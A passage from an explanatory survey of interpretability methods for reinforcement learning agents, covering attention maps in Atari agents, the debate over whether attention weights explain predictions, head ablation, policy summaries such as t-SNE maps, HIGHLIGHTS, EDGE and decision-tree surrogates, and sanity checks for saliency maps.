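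5. A softmax turns the 540 scores into weights that add up to 1: αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). These weights are the attention map.
6. The weights average the values vᵢ into a single list of 184 numbers, the answer: a = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ.
7. The four answers pass through two ordinary layers and the LSTM, which lead to the action probabilities and the critic's estimate. The four queries, the last action and the last reward go in alongside them.

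A query together with its map and answer is called an attention head. The softmax exaggerates differences between scores. If one cell's score is 2.2 higher than another's, it gets about nine times the weight, and if it is 4.6 higher, it gets about a hundred times the weight.

The averaging in step 6 discards most of the grid, and Mott and colleagues regard this bottleneck as the source of the agent's interpretability. A head that spread its weight evenly would average the whole grid together, so training tends to produce maps that concentrate on particular locations. The bottleneck did not hurt play, as the agent's median score was 407% of the human level, against 285% for a comparable network without attention or memory.

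The match score is the sum of a content part, from the 8 numbers that depend on the frames, and a position part, from the 64 that never change. A cell can therefore be bright because of what is in it or because the head gives that position a high score whatever is there. In Enduro, Mott and colleagues found one head that mostly used content to track the player's car and the game score, and another that mostly used position to attend to the stretch of road in front of the car, a pattern they call a tripwire. In Breakout, they describe a bright spot on the ball's path, some way from the paddle, and say that the agent moves towards the ball once the ball crosses that spot.

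Calling an attention pattern a tripwire is a claim about the agent's strategy, and the evidence for it is mostly videos. The team's experiment on Seaquest is stronger. They pasted a picture of a fish into the frames when and where no fish had appeared in training. The attention map highlighted the fish, and the agent turned and fired. Because the fish was only a picture, the shot did nothing, and the agent turned back and fired again. Information from the current frame can reach the policy only through the attention heads' answers, so some head must have passed on information about the fish.

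### Other ways of using the weights

Several agents use the weights to scale the cells of the grid and keep the grid itself. One is region-sensitive Rainbow, which Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, based on a stronger descendant of DQN called Rainbow. Its convolutional layers end in the usual 7 × 7 grid I, with 64 numbers per cell. A small module gives every cell two scores, which become two maps, P₁ and P₂. Most of the games use a softmax for this, and three use a sigmoid, which squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1 separately. The module then passes on

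F = P₁ ⊙ I + P₂ ⊙ I

Only the sum of the two maps reaches the policy, because the formula is equivalent to (P₁ + P₂) ⊙ I. Swapping the maps would therefore not change the agent's behaviour. The paper nevertheless treats them as separate "gazes" with different roles. In Enduro, one follows the player's car and the other follows the cars ahead.

When 13 cars remained to be passed, the second gaze moved from the road to the counter at the bottom of the screen. Yang, Bai and colleagues describe the agent as "celebrating" in advance. But the gaze may have moved because the counter helps predict future reward, since passing more cars earns nothing once it reaches zero. The scaled grid feeds both the state-value branch and the advantage branch of the network, and attention to the counter may contribute only to the state value, without affecting how the agent steers.

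Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, also scale the grid, but they do not make the weights add up to 1. Each weight is ln(1 + eˣ), where x is the cell's score, so one cell's weight can rise without lowering any other. They built two versions, one of which keeps DQN's convolutional layers. It roughly matched or beat the plain network on six games, but its maps were coarse. The other version has small receptive fields and produced sharp maps, but it scored 866 on BeamRider, where the plain network scored 6,949. Part of this gap came from adding up features over the whole grid, which the sharp version had to do to fit into memory. The same summation cut the coarse version's BeamRider score from 6,634 to 3,356.

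The maps suggest that the two versions treat tunnels in Breakout differently. The sharp map jumped to the end of a tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete. The coarse map settled on the top of the screen after the ball had destroyed several bricks there, and stayed when the ball went elsewhere. Nikulin and colleagues speculate that the coarse version has no concept of a tunnel and simply aims wherever it has hit before. They compared their maps with the eye movements of human players, but that comparison does not test how either version treats tunnels.

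Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, went further and threw most of the screen away. Their agent cuts a 96 × 96 colour image into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels. It computes a key and a query, each with only four numbers, for every patch, and matches all patches with all others:

A = softmax((XW_k)(XW_q)ᵀ / √147)

Each row of X holds the 147 numbers of one patch. The softmax works row by row, so the weights each patch assigns across all 529 patches sum to one. The agent adds up the weights each patch receives, keeps the ten patches with the highest totals, and passes only their positions, not their contents, to a small LSTM that chooses the action. Gradient descent does not work well with this top-ten selection, so the team trained the agent with an evolutionary method, which was practical because the agent has only 3,667 trainable parameters.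 The agent solved both test games, a car race and a version of Doom in which the player dodges fireballs.

### The criticism that the maps are displaced

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, object that maps like Mott's do not line up with the screen. In Space Invaders, one head's bright spots sat above and to the left of the enemies, and another's below and to the left. This happens because the usual way of drawing a map stretches the grid over the screen and ignores the overlap between receptive fields. Yang, Bai and colleagues, who had already called this kind of overlay "highly inaccurate", instead light up the pixels that affect the highest score in each map. The resulting patch is in the right place but can be as large as the cell's receptive field, about 18% of the screen.

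The 2025 agent addresses this by moving each filter by its full width, so that patches never overlap. In the recursion for receptive fields, setting the step s equal to the width k multiplies both r and j by k at every layer. The receptive field r is then exactly as wide as the distance j between neighbouring cells, and every pixel belongs to one cell. The agent computes a single softmax map on this grid, scales the features, and sends them through ordinary overlapping layers that make learning easier. It scored worse without these later layers. The full agent's scores on 57 games were similar to those of a version that used overlapping layers throughout.

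The displacement is a fault in the picture but not necessarily in the agent, because the receptive field of a bright cell beside an enemy can still include the enemy.

Pham and Cangelosi also complain that the player's character appears in head 3 in one game and head 1 in another. This objection is weak because Mott and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and nothing in the training assigns a role to a numbered head. Finally, Pham and Cangelosi complain that some maps look random even in games the agent plays reasonably well, such as Boxing. This complaint and their claim that their own maps are clear and accurate in all 57 games both concern plausibility, because they judged the maps by eye. Non-overlapping layers show which pixels a weight belongs to, but not whether the weight matters.

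| Agent | What the weights do | What reaches the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mott and colleagues | Average 540 cells, once per head | Four averages, the queries, the last action and reward |
| Yang, Bai and colleagues | Scale 49 cells | The whole scaled grid |
| Nikulin and colleagues, coarse version | Scale 49 cells, with no fixed total | The whole scaled grid |
| Pham and Cangelosi | Scale cells that share no pixels | The scaled grid, after more convolutional layers |
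| Tang and colleagues | Rank 529 patches | The positions of the top ten |

### Why a weight is not a contribution

Suppose an attention head can attend to only two locations, whose values are already scores for the actions left and right.

| Location | Weight | Value (left, right) | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| B | 0.1 | (0, 10) | (0, 1) |
| Output | | | (0.9, 1.9) |

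The agent goes right by a margin of 1. Location A adds the same amount to both actions, so the whole margin comes from B, although A is nine times as bright on the attention map. If B disappears and its weight goes to A, the output is (1, 1), a tie. If A disappears instead, the output is (0, 10), and the agent still goes right.

Multiplying each weight by the size of its value does not repair the map here. The values of A and B have lengths √2 and 10, so A scores 0.9 × 1.41 ≈ 1.27 and still ranks above B, which scores 0.1 × 10 = 1. The multiplication fails because it ignores the value's direction, meaning whether the value favours one action over another. Region-sensitive Rainbow gives the features of all cells the same length before it applies the weights, which removes differences in size at that point, but the next layer can still respond ten times as strongly to one cell as to another.

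Real agents process the values more than this example does before choosing an action. The 184 numbers in Mott's answers go through several more layers, where the effect of one location can depend on what the others supply. No fixed formula can therefore calculate a location's contribution to the choice from the weights and values alone.

A head's softmax weights must add up to 1 even when nothing on the screen is useful to it, so the weight may fall on a cell whose value the later layers ignore. A cell's weight can also fall only because another cell's score has risen. The layer built by Nikulin and colleagues avoids this competition between cells, but a large weight there can still multiply a value that has no effect on the agent's choice.

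### Memory and other routes to the action

The example assumes that each value describes its own location. In Mott's agent, the convolutional layers give each cell a receptive field 36 pixels wide in the current frame. Through the ConvLSTM, each cell also receives its neighbours' state from the previous step, so information can move one cell per step. It could cross all 20 columns in 19 steps, or about 1.3 seconds of play, and an attention head could read it far from where it appeared on the screen. It is not known whether the trained agents use this route.

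The LSTM near the output also has a memory, so the agent may avoid a ghost it saw in an earlier frame while every attention head gives most of its weight to something else. The LSTM's stored state also determines the queries, so the same frame can produce different attention maps depending on what happened before. The agent benefited from these state-dependent queries in most of the games tested. When Mott and colleagues trained agents with fixed queries instead, final scores were lower on five of seven games, unchanged on Enduro and far higher on Seaquest.

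Some agents also have a direct route around the attention layer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games*, built an agent for adventure games played in words. It keeps a knowledge graph, which is a store of facts such as "kitchen has food". The agent turns the graph and the current score into a query, and uses it to weight four pieces of text, such as the description of the room and the list of items carried. The next step is

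q_low = q_high + Σᵢ αᵢ ⊙ vᵢ

where q_high is the query, and αᵢ and vᵢ are the weights and value of each piece of text. The query itself is part of the result, so information from the graph reaches the choice of action whatever the weights are. If the agent opens a door because of a fact in the graph, the weights on the text need not show it. Xu and colleagues then repeat the operation with q_low as the query and parts of the graph as the values, and again add the query to the result.

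Mott's agent also passes its queries to the policy, along with the last action and reward. None of these contains anything from the current frame, so information from that frame can reach the policy only through the attention layer. This guarantee is useful, but agents that scale a grid of features do not have it in the same form. A weight of 0.01 shrinks a cell's features to a hundredth of their size, but the information is still there, and a later layer can multiply the features by a hundred.

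### What hard selection guarantees

When an agent selects a few patches and discards the rest, the contents of patches with small attention weights no longer reach its policy. After Tang and colleagues' agent chooses its ten patches, its LSTM receives only their 20 coordinates and its own memory. Changes elsewhere on the screen therefore affect the action only if they change which patches are selected or their order.

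The condition matters because every patch helps determine which ten are selected. A change in an unselected patch can alter the selection, and the agent may then act differently because of something that was never highlighted. The guarantee covers how the selected patches determine the action, but not how they are selected.

Tang and colleagues tested the agent's patch selection by altering the scenery of the car race without retraining. Black bars at the sides, a red blob in the background and changed colours lowered the average score only slightly, from 914 to between 866 and 900. But when they replaced the grass with online videos, the agent mostly selected patches of the video, and in one case the car stopped while the selected patches were on a cat.

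A selected patch may also have no effect, since the LSTM can ignore its coordinates. In the Doom game, several of the selected patches usually lay on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially on the portrait in the middle. Tang and colleagues suspect that the agent used these fixed points to judge its distance from the fireballs. This explanation is reasonable for an agent that receives only positions, but they did not test it.

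Tang and colleagues' oddest result came from an agent trained with random noise in place of the grass. All of its selected patches lay on the noise and none on the road, yet it averaged 577 points, where 900 counts as solving the game. With 20 patches instead of ten, it averaged 660. Tang and colleagues call this a noise-avoiding policy, which suggests that the LSTM used the positions of the noisy patches to work out where the road was not. The road still shaped the agent's driving, even though the agent received no direct input from road patches and someone looking at the picture would reasonably conclude that it was ignoring the road.

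### Removing the small weights

Mott and colleagues checked whether their agent relied on the dark parts of its maps. For each head, they set every weight below a fraction t of that head's largest weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. The agent then played with the altered weights. With t = 0.1, the scores over 15 runs per setting were as follows:

| Game | Score as a percentage of normal |
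|---|---|
| Breakout | 88 ± 11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89 ± 13 |
| Seaquest | 116 ± 29 |
| Space Invaders | 98 ± 12 |

They conclude that play did not get worse and that the maps reliably show what information the agent is using. The test supports the first conclusion. Hundreds of nearly black cells could together have supplied something essential, but in these four games they seem not to have. However, the uncertainties are wide, and the Breakout result is compatible with both no loss and a loss of a quarter.

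The second half goes too far. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the cut-off is a tenth of 0.9, or 0.09, so the test would keep location B. The agent would be unchanged and its map just as misleading. The test would also change nothing in a head that gave all 540 cells equal weight, because no cell falls below a tenth of the maximum. Mott and colleagues report that some heads are sharply peaked and others spread out, so the test removed much more from some maps than from others.

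The experiment also never removes a bright cell, so it can show that the agent doesn't need the dark cells, but not which bright cells it does need. The score can stay the same even when the agent's actions change, because the agent can take a different route through a maze and collect the same pellets. Finding out what drives single decisions would require comparing the action probabilities on the same frames with and without particular cells.

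As another check, the team drew blur maps of the same agent. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the blur map for the action probabilities matched one head, and the map for the critic's value matched a head whose weight lay further along the corridors. This partly separates the choice of action from the estimate of reward. But the team judged the matches by eye, and blurring the current frame reveals no more about what the agent remembers than the attention map does.

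### The dispute over language models

Researchers in natural language processing had the same argument, with far more experiments. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined networks that classify texts and answer questions about them. In these networks, an encoder turns each word into a list of numbers, the lists are averaged using the attention weights, and a final layer makes the prediction from that average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

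Neither held up well. On film reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings. For one negative review, the network put much of its weight on the word "waste", but a very different set of weights, with the emphasis on "was", gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little. Exceptions included hospital notes on patients with diabetes, where the answer depended on a few telltale words and moving the weights away from them changed it.

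The same happens in the small example, where swapping the two weights gives an output of (0.1, 9.1) and the agent still goes right. So the agent can make the same choice with a completely different attention map, though this does not mean that location B is unimportant. If the agent instead samples its moves from a softmax over the outputs, the swap raises its chance of going right from 73% to over 99.9%.

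In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the parts of the network that compute them and searched for a new set for each text, so a trained network might never produce the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had conceded that their alternatives might be unlikely under the attention module and that gradients are not a ground truth.

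The reply also applies to Mott's agent. A query of 72 numbers has to generate all 540 weights by matching keys, so it cannot produce many of the maps that one could write in by hand. Shuffling the weights would probably also do more damage in Pong than in a film review. A bad review usually contains several negative words, any of which may be enough to classify it, but Pong has only one ball. The values in Mott's agent also include each cell's position, so moving the weight from the ball to a corner would give the policy the wrong coordinates.

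Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, a weaker requirement than explaining the prediction in terms of the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the predicted category changed. In networks that typically weighted ten or fewer sentences, between 84% and 90% of documents kept their category both when they erased the sentence with the largest weight and when they erased a random one. Erasing a large weight tended to have more effect than erasing a small one. But when they erased items one by one in ranked order until the category changed, ranking by gradients usually took fewer erasures than ranking by weight.

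Their most useful result for agents is that the reliability of attention weights depended on the encoder. A recurrent encoder, which reads the whole text, spread the evidence so widely that they often had to remove a large share of the items before the predicted category changed. With a convolutional encoder that mixed only neighbouring words, they had to remove far fewer. With no encoder, the weights were about as good a guide to which items mattered as gradients, or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern on film reviews, where the correlation of 0.37 rose to about 0.65 with an encoder that handled each word separately.

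By this standard, Mott's maps are the least trustworthy, because the ConvLSTM mixes information between cells over time. The objection about mixing hardly applies to the other two, since Pham and Cangelosi's grid keeps the pixels of different cells separate until after the weighting, and Tang's agent applies attention to raw patches.

Counting changed decisions would work less well for games. Serrano and Smith warn that the measure is too coarse for tasks in which almost anything can change the output. In Seaquest, the best action is often only slightly better than the second best, and a harmless disturbance may swap them. Recording how much expected return the agent loses when it switches would be more informative.

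### Switching off whole heads

Later research on language models, reviewed in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), moved from reading the weights to disabling whole heads. Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little. The heads with the largest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Voita and colleagues found that heads that put large weights on adjacent words were among the least important, while others with lower average weights were essential for handling rare words.

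Removing one head at a time has the same weakness as hiding one feature at a time. Kadem and Zheng note that two heads that do the same job both look unimportant until they are removed together. A large language model has far too many combinations of heads to try, but Mott's agent has four heads, so there are only 15 ways to switch off one or more of them. Testing all 15 could show whether the head that seems to serve the critic in Ms. Pac-Man affects the value estimate more than the choice of action.

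Replacing a head's output with zeros may give the policy an input it never received in training, so some researchers substitute the head's average output. Even a clean result would show only that the agent needs what the head supplies, not that it needs the brightest cell on the head's map. Showing that the agent needs that cell would take a finer intervention, like those researchers have since carried out on the attention heads of a chess-playing network.

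## Visualising a whole policy

Heatmaps and attention weights describe one decision at a time, but an Atari agent makes thousands of decisions in a game. A heatmap of one frame cannot show whether the agent always runs from ghosts or did so only in that frame. Policy visualisation covers behaviour across many states. This approach is common. *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) reviewed 25 papers and classed ten as policy summarisation.

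Nobody can look at every state, so each method discards most of the agent's play.

| Method | Takes in | Draws | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of hidden states | The network's internal activity in many states | A flat map with one dot per state | Most of the distances between states |
| Pattern search | A log of states, actions and rewards | Sequences that recur | What the network computed |
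| Summary of key moments | Games and Q-values | A few short clips | All other moments, and how common each kind is |
| Time-step scores | Whole games and their results | A number for each step | Why the step mattered |
| Surrogate policy | States and the agent's actions | A decision tree or formula | Behaviour too rare or complicated for the simple model |

### Maps of hidden states

The last hidden layer of a DQN has 512 units, and each Q-value is a weighted sum of their activity. States that produce similar activity therefore get similar Q-values. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, used this layer to map the states of Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. They recorded the activity of all 512 units in 120,000 states, compressed each record to 50 numbers, and placed the states on a two-dimensional map with the t-SNE algorithm.

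For every pair of states i and j, t-SNE computes a number pᵢⱼ, which is high if the two states produce very similar activity. A second number, qᵢⱼ, is high if their dots are close together on the map. The algorithm then moves the dots around to make this sum as small as possible:

C = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Since pᵢⱼ is large only for near neighbours, separating two neighbours adds much more to the loss than misjudging the distance between two very different states. Dots that are close together therefore usually represent similar activity, but the distance between two clusters is a poor measure of how much their activity differs.

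The map has no labels, so Zahavy and colleagues wrote programs to read features such as the ball's position or the oxygen level from each frame, and coloured the dots by these features. In Breakout, the agent entered a group of three clusters while it dug a tunnel on the left, and stayed there until the tunnel was finished. In Pac-Man, it collected the four bonus items in a fixed order, starting at the bottom left. In Seaquest, states with a diver on board formed their own clusters, but having a diver did not raise the agent's value estimate. The first states of a game, where blank frames fill up the frame stack, also had their own zones on the map, and the agent's value estimates for them were wrong.

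This is better evidence about strategy than a heatmap because it covers behaviour over many frames. But some of the order comes from the game. Bricks in Breakout do not reappear on the same screen, so no agent could go from a finished tunnel back to an unfinished one. The map does show that the agent did not dig elsewhere before finishing the tunnel.

Colouring and checking the dots takes a lot of manual work, so Zahavy and colleagues also built an automatic version. It sorts the states into 15 to 25 clusters, using their map positions, their estimated values and the states just before and after them. It then draws arrows for the agent's moves between clusters, leaving out any with a probability below 0.1, so the diagram omits rare behaviour. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better on the team's four criteria. Random clusters are easy to beat, though, because the clustering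 algorithm directly minimises one of the criteria, and consecutive frames are so alike that almost any grouping by similarity will reduce jumps between clusters.

### Similar pixels or similar reasons

A cluster may contain states that merely look alike. Atari games reuse the same few scenes, so states that call for the same action often share most of their pixels too. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, used Procgen games, where the scenery varies. They also found that t-SNE's layout changed drastically when they halved the number of states or used a different random seed. They replaced t-SNE with a small network, trained alongside the agent, that converts the agent's internal activity into a position on the map. Another component assigns each position to one of eight clusters. After training, a given state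 always has the same position.

To check whether the clusters reflect more than appearance, they measured how far the screens in each cluster were from that cluster's average image and how often the agent moved to a different cluster from one step to the next.

| Game | Pixel distance, untrained | Pixel distance, trained | Cluster changes, untrained | Cluster changes, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
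| FruitBot | 77 | 100 | 28% | 11% |
| Jumper | 105 | 110 | 58% | 22% |
| Ninja | 88 | 142 | 27% | 27% |

After training, the screens within a cluster were less alike, so pixel similarity does not fully explain the clusters. Random assignment would also make the screens within a cluster less alike, but with eight equal clusters, it would make the cluster change on about 88% of steps. The trained clusters are therefore neither random nor purely visual, but a person still has to decide what they mean.

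A person's label for a cluster can be wrong. In Jumper, the agent searches a cave for carrots using a radar in the corner of the screen. A person would label one cluster as the agent touching a carrot below it. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the carrot from one of these frames, the frame stayed in the same cluster, which suggests that the cluster depends on the radar. Labels need this kind of test, although Zhang and colleagues tried it on only one frame.

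The clusters are also partly a product of the method. The added training pulls the states in each cluster closer together, and the policy receives the cluster number as an input. Zhang and colleagues' t-SNE map of an agent trained without the extra components showed no clear clusters.

Even well-separated clusters can be a poor guide to the agent's decisions. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) built an agent in which each cluster stands for an action and an expected return, such as "right" and 25. A decoder turns the centre of each cluster into a picture. The clusters looked neat, and the Ms. Pac-Man pictures showed yellow blobs in many places, which the researchers took to be memorised positions of Pac-Man. They then predicted the agent's actions by comparing each picture with the current screen. The predictions matched the agent's choice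 at most 30.76% of the time. Three actions made up nearly 65% of the agent's choices, so always guessing the most common one would have been right more than a fifth of the time.

### Patterns in play logs

A simpler approach is to ignore the network and study what the agent did. *DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues) presents an interactive tool for exploring a DQN agent's log of states, actions and rewards. Writing each move in Breakout as L (left), R (right) or N (no move) turns the log of a game into a string of letters that a program can search for patterns. A run such as LRLRLR means that the paddle jittered on the spot.

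The log does not show why the agent jitters. It may be lining up the paddle with the ball, or the Q-values of left and right may be so close that tiny changes on the screen keep reversing their order. Such patterns are easiest to read when the agent has few possible moves. Saldanha et al. (2019), in *ReLVis*, criticise DQNViz for being specialised to a single environment with a small set of actions.

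### Selecting the important moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, summarise an agent's play in a short video, like the reels that football scouts watch. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The program runs the agent through 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and keeps the five most important states, with a minimum gap between them. It shows each one in a clip of 40 states, most of them from before the important state, so that viewers can see what led up to it. People picked the stronger of two agents more often after watching these clips than after watching random ones.

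Like SARFA, this formula gives no credit to an event that affects all moves equally. But it has a different weakness, which two invented states illustrate:

| Q-values | Importance | Gap between the best two actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.9, 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10, 6, 6 | 4 | 4 |

In the first state, one move is disastrous, but the agent is unlikely to make it, and the choice between the other two hardly matters. In the second state, only one move is good, so a viewer would learn more from watching the agent there. HIGHLIGHTS nevertheless ranks the first state higher. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure may not make sense in games with many actions, where the agent never considers the worst one.

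The rule also depends on the agent's own estimates. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous may give similar Q-values to every move near a ghost, and its summary would then leave out the moments that would show this problem. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents.

The most important states can be very similar to one another. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. Neither version shows how often a behaviour occurs. If two of the five clips show Ms. Pac-Man eating a ghost, the viewer cannot tell whether this happens in every game or happened only twice in 50 games.

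### Finding the steps that decided the result

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, work from the results of finished games. Their method needs the states, actions and final rewards of many games, but no access to the agent's network or Q-values:

1. A recurrent network converts the state and action at each step into a list of numbers, and does the same for the game as a whole.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, converts these lists into one number Fₜ for each time step t. It takes into account both similar steps and similar games.
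3. A linear formula predicts the final reward y from these numbers: y = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + noise.
4. The weight wₜ gives the importance of step t.

The main version uses the same weights for every game, so w₅₇ refers to the 57th step of each one. This is reasonable for Pong if the games start alike and unfold in similar ways, but it would make little sense if each game had a new level. Guo and colleagues also describe a version with separate weights for each game.

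To test an explanation, they find the longest unbroken run among its most important steps. They replay the game up to that run, substitute random actions during it and let the agent finish the game. If the run covers l of the game's T steps and the final reward changes by d, out of a possible dₘₐₓ, then

score = log(l/T) − log(|d|/dₘₐₓ)

This is called a fidelity score, although it is closer to a test of faithfulness. Lower scores are better. Ten steps out of 1,000 get a score of about −3.9 if they change the reward by half the maximum amount, while a run of 100 steps that changes it by the full amount gets a worse score, −2.3. EDGE had the best scores in Pong and in two games with simulated humanoid robots.

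In another test, they found the 30 steps that were most often critical in 2,000 games the agent had won. They then made the agent act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. The table shows by how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell.

| Game | Steps chosen by EDGE | Steps chosen by the best of four rival methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 65 | 30 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35 | 34 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 43 | 41 |

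EDGE was clearly ahead only in Pong. The drops also need a comparison with 30 randomly chosen steps, because random actions at almost any point could do some harm.

A step can predict the result without causing it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE marked the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. If so, the mistake came earlier, and the last steps are informative because the agent was by then almost certain to lose the point. A model trained to predict results cannot distinguish steps that cause a result from steps that only predict it.

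Guo and colleagues also tried to turn losses into wins. They replayed lost games with random actions at the five most critical consecutive steps, ten times per game, and had the agent reuse any actions that led to a win. Its win rate rose by only 1.2 to 2.9 points across the three games. Ten random attempts may have missed better moves, but the gain would also be small if many of the critical steps came too late to change the result.

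### Copying the agent with a simpler policy

A surrogate policy is a simpler model trained to copy the agent's actions. One common choice is a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted trees to agents for two Atari games and for LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down softly. One path through a LunarLander tree fires the main engine if the craft is falling at a speed of 0.1 or more and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. The Atari trees are much harder to understand because a network first condenses the screen into 16 unnamed numbers, so a typical question is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81.

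The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of states in which it picks the same action as the agent:

F = (1/|S|) Σₛ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

Here S is the set of test states, π is the agent's policy and π̂ is the surrogate. The bracket is 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise.

This average gives every state equal weight. Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 frames of Ms. Pac-Man, no ghost is nearby and a wrong move lowers expected return by 0.01. In the other 50, a ghost is close and a wrong move lowers expected return by 2.

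| Surrogate | Where it disagrees with the agent | Fidelity | Total cost of the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 50 of the quiet frames | 95% | 0.5 |
| Tree B | All 50 dangerous frames | 95% | 100 |

Tree B is wrong every time a ghost is close, but it has the same fidelity as tree A. Ordinary training does not prevent this, because it also scores the tree by the number of frames it gets right, and quiet frames are far more common. A small tree may therefore use all its questions on quiet frames. Weighting each disagreement by how much harm the wrong action would do would distinguish the two trees.

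Fidelity on the agent's own frames is also weak evidence of how the surrogate will play. One wrong move can take the surrogate into a state that the agent never visited, so the surrogate was not trained on it.

The choice of training states introduces a further error. SILVER, a method from 2025, fits its surrogate to a small set of borderline states. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extend it from games with two actions to games with many:

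1. Compute a Shapley value for each of the 16 features in the states from 1,000 games.
2. Sort the states into clusters with similar Shapley values, using as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find a state that is about equally far from both centres.
4. Record which action the agent takes in each of these borderline states. (The original SILVER infers the action from the clusters.)
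5. Fit a decision tree or a formula to these states and actions.

With k actions there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of clusters, which gives 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the racing game RoadRunner. A tree fitted to 36 borderline states has to represent the whole policy, including the ordinary situations that the selection left out. The clusters also need not correspond to actions. An agent can go left for two different reasons, and the Shapley values would then differ even though the action is the same.

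Qian and Zhao found that fidelity was a poor guide to how well the surrogates played. One surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with the agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. A tree for RoadRunner agreed in only 54.7% of states but outscored the agent it was copying.

*ReShap* trains on every state the agent visits instead of on borderline states, but the mismatch between fidelity and return remains. For one LunarLander agent, a tree agreed with the agent in 78% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features and picks the highest, agreed in 73% and earned 198.4%. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for replacing the agent, but a surrogate that earns nearly twice the agent's return is misleading as an explanation because it leaves out the agent's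 mistakes.

A third type of surrogate did far worse. It used a single linear formula to predict the action's number and rounded the result. If the features support actions 2 and 8 equally, such a formula may choose action 5, which can be an unrelated move. In RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, these surrogates earned almost no reward.

High fidelity can also be trivial. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action in all 173,506 recorded frames, so a tree with no questions copied it perfectly. For the other agents, Qian and colleagues print only the first three levels of each tree to keep it legible. They measured fidelity and return on the full trees, so those scores do not apply to the printed versions.

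## Testing maps by randomising the network and masking the screen

Researchers use two tests that need no human judge to check whether a heatmap is faithful and not just plausible. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. The other hides or reveals pixels in the order of their scores on the map and measures how the network's output changes. Both tests come from research on image classifiers.

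### Randomising the weights

If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Draw the map of an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and draw the map of the same image again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, draw another map, and continue until no trained weights remain.
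4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They measured similarity in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark, and another measure compares edges.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed. It is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its map of a bird stayed almost the same when every weight was random. The map also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training.

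For methods that multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, the ranking of the signed scores lost its correlation with the original ranking almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird remained visible. This is because part of the map's shape comes from the image. In a network with two pixels and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the scores are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, so a black pixel (x = 0) scores zero whatever its weight, as it does under the usual LRP rule. Maps of this kind could therefore look sensible even for an untrained agent.

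Passing the test is only weak evidence for a method. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and then drew noise would pass, because its maps would change completely with every new set of weights.

Whether a method fails the test can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the correct label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these tasks. If an image contains a single object on a plain background, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight that object, so it is hard to distinguish them with the test.

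### The blur method and the output layer

Huber and colleagues ran the test on five perturbation methods: occlusion, blur, RISE, LIME and SARFA. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite and used 1,000 states from each game. Pairs of random maps had an average similarity below 0.04 on all three measures, so a high similarity after randomisation would be a warning sign.

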